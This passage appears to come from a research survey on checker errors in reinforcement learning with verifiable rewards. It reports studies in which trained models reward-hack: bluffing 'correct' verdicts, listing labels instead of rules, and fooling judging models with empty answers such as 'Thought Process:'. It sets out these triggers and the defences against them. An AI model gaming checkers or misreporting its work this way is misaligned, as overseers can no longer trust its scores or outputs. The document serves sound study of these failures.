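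Even the corrected figure depends on which model is the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4 found passing patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix on 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives. If we count only patches that behave differently on an input the issue describes, the rates drop to 8.2% and 21.8%. All 49 tasks come from only two projects, Django and the astronomy library astropy.

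An attacker shows what the tests would accept, which may be very different from what a model submits in ordinary training, so Rajan also examined 873 passing attempts from data that developers had used to fine-tune a coding agent. On a case described in the issue, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the reference fix. A language model reviewed these and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, while other model reviews gave shares between 6.4% and 10.5%. In samples from two other training sets, the shares were 5.4% and 2.3%. Two of the nine wrong fixes in the last set passed because the tests covered only unrelated work that the developers had included in the same change, so a patch that ignored the issue entirely still got full reward.

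METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) looks at a broader goal, whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this baseline, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

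The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others because of poor style. Tests that ignore style have a coverage gap if the designer wants code that the project would accept, but not if the designer only wants working code. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

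| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Passing patches by leading agents that fail stronger tests | 19.8% |
| Rajan | Tasks whose tests accept an attacker's patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix | 22.4% or 57.8%, depending on the attacker |
| Rajan | Passing attempts in training data that a model judged wrong | 2.3% to 6.9% |
| METR | Passing AI patches that maintainers would not merge, after adjustment | About half |

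The third row is the most relevant to training because it counts wrong patches that the tests rewarded. This count is probably too low, since Rajan's method can miss faults that its probes don't trigger. Also, no person labelled those cases.

### Formal statements that miss the problem

A proof in Lean can be valid and still not solve the intended problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of mathematics problems that people or language models had translated into Lean. Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings across 13 released versions, which together hold about 10,000 problems. For 398 of the warnings, a program could prove that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These counts are not error rates, because the versions overlap, and 208 of the 398 proven faults come from one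 collection, ProverBench.

Some faults make a problem easier than intended. One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but the Lean version omits the second part. Another version has assumptions that contradict each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, the proof needs none of the intended mathematics. Lean's arithmetic also has conventions that can change what a formula means. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero.

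Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recount how Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, resolved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

Other faults make a problem impossible to solve. The researchers tried two theorem-proving models on 20 statements with proven faults, and neither model solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. An unprovable statement in a training set wastes compute because every attempt at it fails.

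A statement that is too weak may do little harm in training. If the goal is general skill at proving theorems, proving a mistranslated one can still be good practice. The mismatch matters when someone wants the original problem solved, or when many statements have contradictory assumptions and the model learns to look for them.

### Rubrics that leave out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a better judge makes up for a poor rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, using GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate of their two judges. The judge's scores during training closely followed those of a panel of three frontier models using the same rubrics, so large judging errors were not the main problem. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's, but Gupta and Joshi report that judges without it preferred the untrained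 model on 78.4% of prompts.

The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the gains were on criteria that an answer meets by mentioning something, and no criterion in these rubrics had a negative weight. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this encouraged long answers with many claims, but their evidence for this cause is only correlational.

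*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal and traced part of it to how the reward adds up the criteria. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics and had the same judge score the results on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria written for each question, the kind used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set written by physicians, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

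In a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing the crucial criterion by meeting many easy ones. Suppose a rubric has one crucial criterion with a weight of 5 and ten minor criteria with a weight of 1 each. An answer that meets only the ten minor criteria scores 10/15 = 0.67. An answer that meets the crucial criterion and three minor ones scores 8/15 = 0.53. Now suppose the developer groups the crucial criterion with those three minor ones, puts the other seven in a second group, and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The first answer then scores 7/15 = 0.47, and the second still scores 0.53.

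Grouping the original criteria this way, without rewording them, let the trained model recover about a third of the lost score. The full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. With the full method, the trained model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The way the criteria are added up is therefore part of the problem, but most of the loss remains. Making the answers 42% shorter didn't help.

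The reward's weakness was visible before any training. The paper edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward, in points |
|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

A paraphrase with the same meaning moved the reward by about one point, so deleting the most important advice lowered the reward no more than rewording the answer did. Two judges without a rubric usually preferred the untrained model in medicine, but both almost always preferred the trained one in creative and other writing.

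### What a final answer leaves out

An answer matcher checks only the final answer, so it has a coverage gap if the designer also wants sound reasoning. This gap matters more when the answer is easy to guess. A random guess is right 25% of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options, but almost never when the answer is a ten-digit number.

Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark in which models were meant to find a general rule that explains the labels in a set of examples. The checker compared only the labels, so a model could pass by listing each example's label instead of finding a rule. One model trained with RLVR did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

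A checker also cannot confirm some true claims. In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), models inspect short Python functions. The model can say that a function is correct, or say that it is buggy and give an input on which it fails. Running the function on that input confirms the bug, but no set of tests can confirm in general that a function is correct.

In the experiment, the reward paid an amount $b$ whenever the model said "correct". It paid $r$ for an input that really exposed a bug and nothing for one that didn't. The researchers deliberately did not check the "correct" verdicts, so every buggy function stood in for one whose bug the tests miss. On such a function, saying "correct" is a bluff that always pays $b$. An honest attempt pays $r$ only if the input works, which happens with some probability $p$. The honest attempt has the higher expected reward when

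$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One of the models, a Qwen coder, found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts before training. If a working input and a bluff received the same reward, an honest attempt would average 0.735 times the reward of a bluff. For honest attempts to average at least as much as bluffs, the reward for a working input, $r$, has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff, $b$.

In a second task, the model had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules, and prove it if so. If the model answered yes but gave an invalid proof, the checker couldn't distinguish an honest failure to prove a true claim from a bluff about a false one. Any partial credit for honest failures would therefore also go to bluffs.

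Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in near-total bluffing. Just below 1, the result depended on whether the model got better at honest attempts quickly enough. With a ratio of 0.95 on the easier proof task, all four runs drifted toward bluffing, then recovered to 68–85% honest verdicts. Four control runs rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. All four collapsed into bluffing because better attempts didn't increase the reward.

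Raising the reward for honesty works only up to a point. Verdicts on buggy functions and on correct ones influence each other, so a large reward for finding bugs also teaches the model to report bugs that aren't there. At a ratio of 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct functions correct. Rewarding only valid proofs was a better solution on the proof task, where the model could prove either verdict, and models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest. This solution is harder to use for bug repair because ordinary software rarely comes with a proof of correctness.

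On the easier proof task, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before training. The classifier could still read off the right verdict after the model had begun to bluff, so the bluffing models had not simply lost the ability to recognize the truth.

### A gap that did little harm

A gap in the tests doesn't always make the trained model worse. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. One version of the training used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used a different set of about 105 per problem. Everything else was the same. Zhang ran each version five times, with 400 updates per run.

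The weaker tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. But when Zhang used the larger suites to score the models on 292 new problems, those trained on the weaker tests were only 0.20 points behind. The statistical upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the limit Zhang had set in advance for calling the difference small.

The weaker tests did reward wrong code. On the 77 problems that an earlier check had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the others. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of these failing programs and judged 47.57% of them to be wrong. The rest had mostly failed for other reasons, such as invalid test inputs or mistakes in the extra tests. A stricter suite thus exaggerates the problem somewhat, which is a reason for caution about other estimates that rely on added tests.

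Training apparently did not make the model better at finding the gaps. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite was about 15% both early and late in training, and it did not grow when Zhang continued training to 800 updates. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. When a wrong program and a right one both pass, they get the same advantage, so the update does not favor the wrong one. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, however, every passing program failed the larger suite, so the update could reinforce only wrong programs.

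The result is less reassuring because the models learned little. They improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on the HumanEval problems that made up the rest of the 292. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that gain. Two other small models showed the same pattern, but Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. On new problems with leaky tests, the models trained on the larger suite were 1.60 points ahead, though five problems accounted for most of that gap.

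### How much coverage a task needs

The medical and Python results differ partly because of what the untested part of the goal costs to get right. Suppose half of a model's patches handle a requirement that the tests ignore, and half don't. If both kinds pass 50% of the time, their average rewards are equal and training has no reason to favour either. But if skipping the requirement makes it easier to pass, so that careless patches pass 60% of the time and careful ones 40%, the careless ones score 0.1 above the average and the careful ones 0.1 below. Training then pushes the model toward careless patches. (How a model comes to exploit such a gap is the subject of the next section.)

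In the medical rubrics, easy extras earned more reward than the key decision, while in Zhang's experiment wrong programs earned no more than right ones. A requirement therefore needs its own test most when it takes effort to meet or competes with something the checker rewards.

Coverage also matters less when the tested and untested parts of a goal tend to succeed together. A sorting function that handles several very different lists will probably handle others, so a few good tests may be enough. But a program can do everything its users expect and still be insecure. One of the wrong fixes that Rajan found in the training data removed a login service's checks for a secure connection and still passed every test. Counting tests is a poor way to measure coverage in such cases, because one missing test may matter more than the other 52.

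For some tasks, exact checks can test only part of the goal. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these tasks partially verifiable. For example, a program might be able to compare the final answer to a question about an image with a key, while a judge has to decide whether the response describes the image correctly. The paper's method splits the goal into criteria and uses exact checks where possible and a judging model for the rest. A response that clearly fails an essential criterion gets zero reward, however well it does on the others.

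A method that checks more than the final answer raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data, compared with rewarding only the final answer. The method also rescales scores within each group and uses a specially trained judge, so wider coverage may account for only part of the gain.

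## Resistance to exploitation: errors a model can learn to trigger

If a flaw in the checker lets a wrong way of answering pass more often than honest attempts do, training makes that way of answering more common, which raises the checker's error rate.

### How training finds a false positive

Suppose a careful patch for the Django bug passes 30% of the time and is correct whenever it passes. In 1% of attempts, the model instead writes a quick patch that adds a truthiness check, which always passes and is always wrong. About 8% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one quick patch. In a group where one quick patch and two careful patches pass and five careful patches fail, the quick patch gets an advantage of +1.29, while the seven careful patches average −0.18. The update makes quick patches more likely, so later groups contain more of them, and training reinforces those too.

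Rad and colleagues derived their equation for right and wrong answers, but it works for any two competing approaches. Let $x$ be the share of attempts that take the shortcut, $u$ the shortcut's pass rate and $h$ the pass rate of honest attempts. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{u-h}{\tilde\sigma}\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

The shortcut spreads only while it passes more often than honest attempts do. Its speed depends heavily on how common it already is. In this example, it grows about 80 times as fast when it makes up 10% of attempts as when it makes up 1%, so it can stay rare for a long time and then take over quickly. If honest attempts start passing almost every time before then, the shortcut has little advantage left and hardly spreads.

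The table shows what happens if honest attempts never improve.

| Attempts that take the shortcut | False-positive rate | Checker's reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 14% | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 59% | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 93% | 0.93 | 0.03 |

If the errors were random, their rate would still be 1.4% in the last row. Instead, $J$ falls from 0.99 to 0.07 even though the tests haven't changed. A developer who watches only the checker's reward sees it triple.

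### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied this process by adding known errors to a perfect checker. Their task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so the researchers could track both the intended and the faulty reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 updates, each on 64 questions with four rollouts per question. The table gives the share of 500 new questions that each model answered correctly on a single attempt.

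| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
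| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly just delayed learning. When the checker rejected answers with the formula marker, the models stopped using the marker and then learned arithmetic as usual. Even a checker that rejected every right answer written in English only slowed them down. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repeated English words.

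When approximate answers were accepted, performance plateaued. By about the 50th update, the false-positive rate was close to 100%, so nearly every rollout passed and comparing rollouts within a group no longer provided a training signal. The models kept what they had learned by then but didn't learn to give exact answers. Performance also plateaued with the "Certainly" trigger, because the models opened with that word and did the sum much as before.

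Performance collapsed with the "python" trigger. The models wrote Python-like code that was never run and made up its output, rather than just adding the word to an ordinary solution. For the sum above, one such answer was −33.054 instead of 79.637. The Qwen model fell from 20.6% to 0.6% during this training, while a separate copy trained with the perfect checker reached 85.6%.

These patterns also appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The size of the gains is harder to interpret, because just sampling the untrained Qwen model less randomly raised its score from 20.6% to 53.3%. Part of the improvement in the plateau runs may therefore come from greater consistency rather than better arithmetic.

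### Which triggers do the damage

Both words always earned full reward, so the difference between them must come from what the models did while producing them. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$, which is the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

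Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage of output $y_i$ under the intended reward. In a group of eight outputs with two right answers and six wrong ones, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A word that appears in one right answer and one wrong answer then has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while a word that appears only in wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

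The researchers tested the measure by taking 10,240 outputs from the untrained OLMo model and listing three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, using a checker that accepted any output containing that phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final intended reward |
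|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage leads to collapse. One such phrase, "Reason step by", comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" has almost the same conditional advantage but was less than half as common. Outputs with this phrase became rarer as the model learned arithmetic, so the error faded before training could reinforce it.

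Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether or not they were common. Because these phrases accompany good answers, they spread along with those answers until nearly every output contains one, and the checker then accepts nearly everything.

Gupta and Joshi's survey describes the predictor as conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency, but the original paper treats the two as separate factors, and the four runs show why. The products are about −1.7 points for "reason step by", −0.8 for "let me verify", and +1.1 and +3.3 for the other two phrases. "Let me verify" had the best result despite having the second-lowest product, so a higher product doesn't reliably mean a better or a worse outcome. The evidence is limited because each phrase had one run on one kind of arithmetic, and the phrases' initial frequencies all fell within a threefold range.

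### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that a checker accepted, so that it accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted both, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because one-sided errors push the model toward systematic over- or underestimates.

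Whether a flaw ruins training can also depend on the policy. In a repeat of the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, the model never wrote the trigger word "python", so the false-positive rate stayed at zero and training went normally.

How reliably the trigger works also matters. When "python" was rewarded only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not end in full collapse, and the Qwen model began to recover after about 100 updates. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the error, even though the trigger was initially rewarded more often than honest attempts, which succeeded only about 20% of the time at the start. Presumably honest attempts improved fast enough to pass 50% while the models still rarely produced the trigger.

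Some triggers are hard for a model to learn to produce. When a checker accepted any answer within a certain length range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. The exceptions were wide ranges and lengths near 300, which is close to the length the model's answers tend toward anyway.

### Judges that reward empty answers

Judging models have triggers that nobody planted. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe finding such a trigger when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B judging whether each response matched a reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of the trained model's responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of all the trained model's responses.

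Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". The table shows each judge's average acceptance rate for these responses across five sets of questions, and its highest rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
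| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses about five times as often as Qwen2.5-7B, so a larger judge is not necessarily safer. The paper's tentative explanation is that large judges tend to solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response.

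Li, Wu and Liu (2025) show in *AdvJudge-Zero* that luck partly determines whether a policy finds such a trigger. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 competition problems in ten runs with different random seeds, using Qwen3-30B as the judge. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers among the run's 8,000 outputs. Five of the ten runs collapsed, so a developer who did only one run would have had an even chance of missing the collapse. On the easier GSM8K problems, three of ten runs collapsed. Across all 20 runs, 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty.

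### A more accurate judge that trained worse

Improving a judge's accuracy can make it easier to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) checked mathematics answers with a rule-based matcher and had a judging model reconsider the answers the matcher rejected. On those rejected answers, fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter judge raised the share of correct answers it recognized from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct from 68% to 73%.

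When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B against the fine-tuned judge, the reward jumped after about 450 updates. They had GPT-4o regrade a sample of answers at each checkpoint, and its grades indicated that the policy was getting worse. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. The table compares the best checkpoint of each run with those from two other set-ups. The first two rows are averages over six mathematics tests, and the last row is for a test of graduate-level science.

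| Training data | Matcher only | With the fine-tuned judge | With general-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (mathematics) | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 |

On two of the three datasets, the fine-tuned judge did worse than no judge. On DeepscaleR, its best checkpoint slightly outperformed the matcher, but that checkpoint came before the collapse. Fine-tuning a judge isn't always harmful, since general-verifier is also fine-tuned and improved every result.

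However, when Li and colleagues used general-verifier as the sole source of reward, all five of their runs collapsed. The policy submitted solutions that stopped before reaching an answer, and the judge made up an answer and approved it. Huang and colleagues gave the judge only an extracted final answer, which may have prevented this exploit. It is therefore safer to call a combination of judge, prompt and policy robust than to call the judge robust on its own.

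Process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy trained on such a model's scores lost 43% of its gain in reward when the researchers rephrased its answers. That part of the gain had evidently come from wording rather than logic. The reward model had withstood direct attacks that used its internal gradients, but this did not protect it during training. In another study, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that used a process reward model to score whole solutions fell from 71.11% to 31.16% on GSM8K.

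### A deterministic checker can be fooled too

A checker with no neural network can also have exploitable errors. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied the rule-finding benchmark on which models had listed labels instead of finding a rule. Each task describes some trains and labels each one as eastbound or not. The model must write a logical rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker compares only the labels, so it also passes an answer that says "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east" and so on.

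Helff and colleagues detect this shortcut by renaming the trains and cars and rerunning the same answer. A real rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails because the names no longer exist. Some answers listed the trains openly. Others phrased the list as a rule, such as that a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1, which looks genuine at a glance.

The GPT-5 models and OLMo 3, which had been trained with RLVR, took this shortcut, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. These models differ in many other ways, so Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, training two copies of one base model and changing only the checker. With the original checker, a gap opened between the reward and the score on renamed tasks, starting around update 250 according to Gupta and Joshi. With a checker that used renamed tasks, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment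 is good evidence that the checker caused the shortcut, though it covers only one kind of puzzle.

In coding environments, some models have gone further and learned to tamper with the tests that score them.

### What makes exploitation more likely

Scarce honest reward is the clearest risk factor. The equation for a shortcut's spread may explain why, since the shortcut grows faster when the gap between its pass rate $u$ and the honest pass rate $h$ is larger. A shortcut that always passes grows several times faster when honest attempts pass 30% of the time than when they pass 90% of the time. Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easiest levels of their benchmark and 458 in the ten hardest. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, policies whose first attempts to cheat failed went back to honest work for a while and then cheated successfully. They did this most readily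 when honest reward was scarce.

Whether stronger policies are more dangerous is less clear. Helff and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Huang and colleagues suspect that one of their training runs escaped exploitation because the policy was weak. Before it was fine-tuned, their judge accepted meaningless symbols 23.6% of the time when they tested it directly, but the policy never exploited this in training.

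The results of Li and colleagues suggest the opposite. A 7-billion-parameter policy got between 96 and 191 wrong answers past the same judge in each of three runs, while the 0.5-billion-parameter policy averaged 655. A few extreme runs raised that average, though, and the smaller policy's median was 168. Three runs are also too few to show that a stronger policy would avoid such extremes.

These findings may be compatible, because greater ability can have two opposing effects. It raises the pass rate of honest work, which makes shortcuts less attractive, but it also makes more elaborate shortcuts possible. A stronger policy gains less from submitting an empty answer, which takes no skill, but it may learn to disguise a list as a logical rule, which takes enough skill that a weak policy might never try it.

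A policy can also learn shortcuts before reinforcement learning, because developers often first fine-tune it on another model's worked solutions, which may contain them. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, only 1.2% of the solutions contained shortcuts. Two of the six models fine-tuned on the full set, both from the Qwen family, began cheating within 100 updates, and their intended reward collapsed. Without this fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their intended reward only levelled off. These proportions are too similar to show that learning shortcuts from fine-tuning makes cheating more common, but it may make cheating more severe.

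One would expect this from the equation, because a shortcut that already appears in one attempt in 100 has a large head start over one the policy would have to discover by chance.

### Hardening a judge

Researchers have tested several defences, but usually against one weakness at a time. Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tried a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

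The most direct defence is to train the judge on responses that fool it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their Qwen3-30B judge on a mixture of right answers, ordinary wrong answers and responses known to fool judges, then repeated the ten training runs on competition problems.

| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted per run, average | 655 | 42 |
| Wrong answers accepted per run, median | 168 | 40 |
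| Runs that collapsed | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy's accuracy | 15.4% | 19.0% |

The hardened judge also prevented all three collapses on GSM8K. Although its training concentrated on other kinds of deceptive response, the number of empty answers it accepted fell from 11,594 to 74 across both datasets, so the defence extended beyond the examples that motivated it. But Gupta and Joshi report that when the researchers searched for new deceptive responses, hardened judges still accepted them 8.75% to 31% of the time. A policy that trained for longer or explored more widely might find some of these responses.

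Zhao and colleagues used a simpler method. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten empty responses they tested only 0.1% of the time on average, and it agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. They tested the judge on fixed responses, not as a source of reward, so how well it would resist exploitation during training is unknown.

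Changing the judge's set-up can also help. When the prompt left out the question and showed only the response and the reference, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty responses fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where the judge often needs the question to interpret the answer. Asking judges to reason before their verdict and taking a majority of five votes was unreliable. It lowered the average acceptance rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

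A judge that gives its verdict directly may be safer than one that writes out its reasoning first, because there is no written reasoning for a misleading response to influence. Huang and colleagues tried this with xVerify-3B. Its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and the policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME was still at its highest, 21.7%, in the final updates. They tested only one policy on one mathematics dataset.

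### Structural checks

Helff and colleagues' renaming test is a structural check. It changes something that should not matter to a genuine solution and runs the attempt again. Such checks can take little extra work, since the same program does both runs, and the policy earns no reward for the shortcut they target. In bug repair, a test could use different file names each time to catch patches like the one Rajan found, which worked only for the names in the existing test.

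But each structural check closes only the loophole somebody thought of. Renaming the inputs would not catch the truthiness mistake in the Django patch, because it appears only when a value is empty, whatever the value's name. Renaming may also be the wrong check for another task, where the names are part of the problem.

Developers can also limit when a vulnerable checker affects training. The study in which process reward models ruined a policy avoided the problem by using the reward model only when every rollout in a group had failed. The final-answer check alone scored groups with at least one success, so the reward model supplied a signal only where that check provided none.

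### Periodic use of a trusted checker

A developer who has a reliable but resource-intensive checker can use it for some updates and a lighter one for the rest. Egashira and colleagues tried this with the errors they had planted. Where those errors had made training plateau, using the perfect checker for one update in ten was enough that training was only delayed. With the "python" trigger, training still collapsed at that rate, though a little more slowly, and preventing the collapse took the perfect checker on every second update.

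In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both checkers. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the updates that used the perfect one. This explains why the method gets training past a plateau, but it also means that most of the faulty checker's checks were wasted.

At the HealthBench prices given earlier, using Claude Opus 4.6 for every tenth update and Gemma 4 26B for the others would cost about 30 times as much as using Gemma throughout, and using Opus for every second update would cost nearly 150 times as much. The experiment also assumed a perfect checker, but every judging model makes errors.

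Trusted checks could be more effective if they guided the other updates instead of alternating with them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes auditing some responses for correctness and using the results to adjust training. This reduced cheating and increased correctness in contextual bandits, simplified problems in which each question calls for a single choice. It is not yet known whether a few audits would be enough for a policy that edits code over dozens of steps.

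Another method detects cheating from the policy's internal activations. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers found a direction in a model's activations that tracked its use of shortcuts. During training, the researchers lowered the advantage of any rollout that scored high in that direction. The share of rollouts that cheated fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the model's success rate on programming problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the same direction only when the finished model generated answers still left 72.3% of rollouts cheating.

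## Why a cheap checker that can be fooled is not verification

A checker that a model can learn to fool still produces scores, often with little work. Whether that counts as verification is partly a matter of definition, but the definition matters because people use the word when deciding which tasks are ready for training. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) defines a verifier as sound, meaning that its acceptances track the truth, less work to run than producing an attempt, and robust, meaning that a model trained against it cannot systematically earn reward for false claims.

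1. A pass is evidence that an attempt is right only if wrong attempts pass much less often than right ones.
2. Training searches for whatever passes and makes it more common, whether or not it is right.
3. The share of wrong attempts that pass can therefore rise during training, so accuracy measured on today's outputs does not carry over to the trained model.
4. If training can teach a model to fool the checker, a pass from the trained model is not good evidence, and the check is not verification.

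Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence. With a false-positive rate of $a$ and a false-negative rate of $b$,

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{1-b}{a}$$

Suppose 20% of a model's patches are right, and the checker passes 5% of wrong patches ($a$) and rejects 10% of right ones ($b$). A pass then multiplies the odds that a patch is right by 18, which raises the probability from 20% to 82%. If training raises $a$ to 90%, the multiplier falls to 1, and a pass is no evidence that the patch is right. The price of the check doesn't affect the multiplier. If anything, a low price makes the problem worse, because the same budget allows a longer search, which can find more wrong patches that pass.

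A checker's error rate can rise as the generator gets stronger or as training proceeds. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker working without a reference answer rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. That study involved no training. In medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer did not actually meet grew from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

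### Soundness against every strategy

Theoretical computer science has had a strict version of the robustness requirement since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) defines such a proof by two conditions. Completeness means that the honest prover convinces the verifier of any true statement with probability at least $1-\mu$. Soundness means that no prover strategy convinces the verifier of a false statement with probability above $\mu$. The error $\mu$ becomes negligible as statements get longer.

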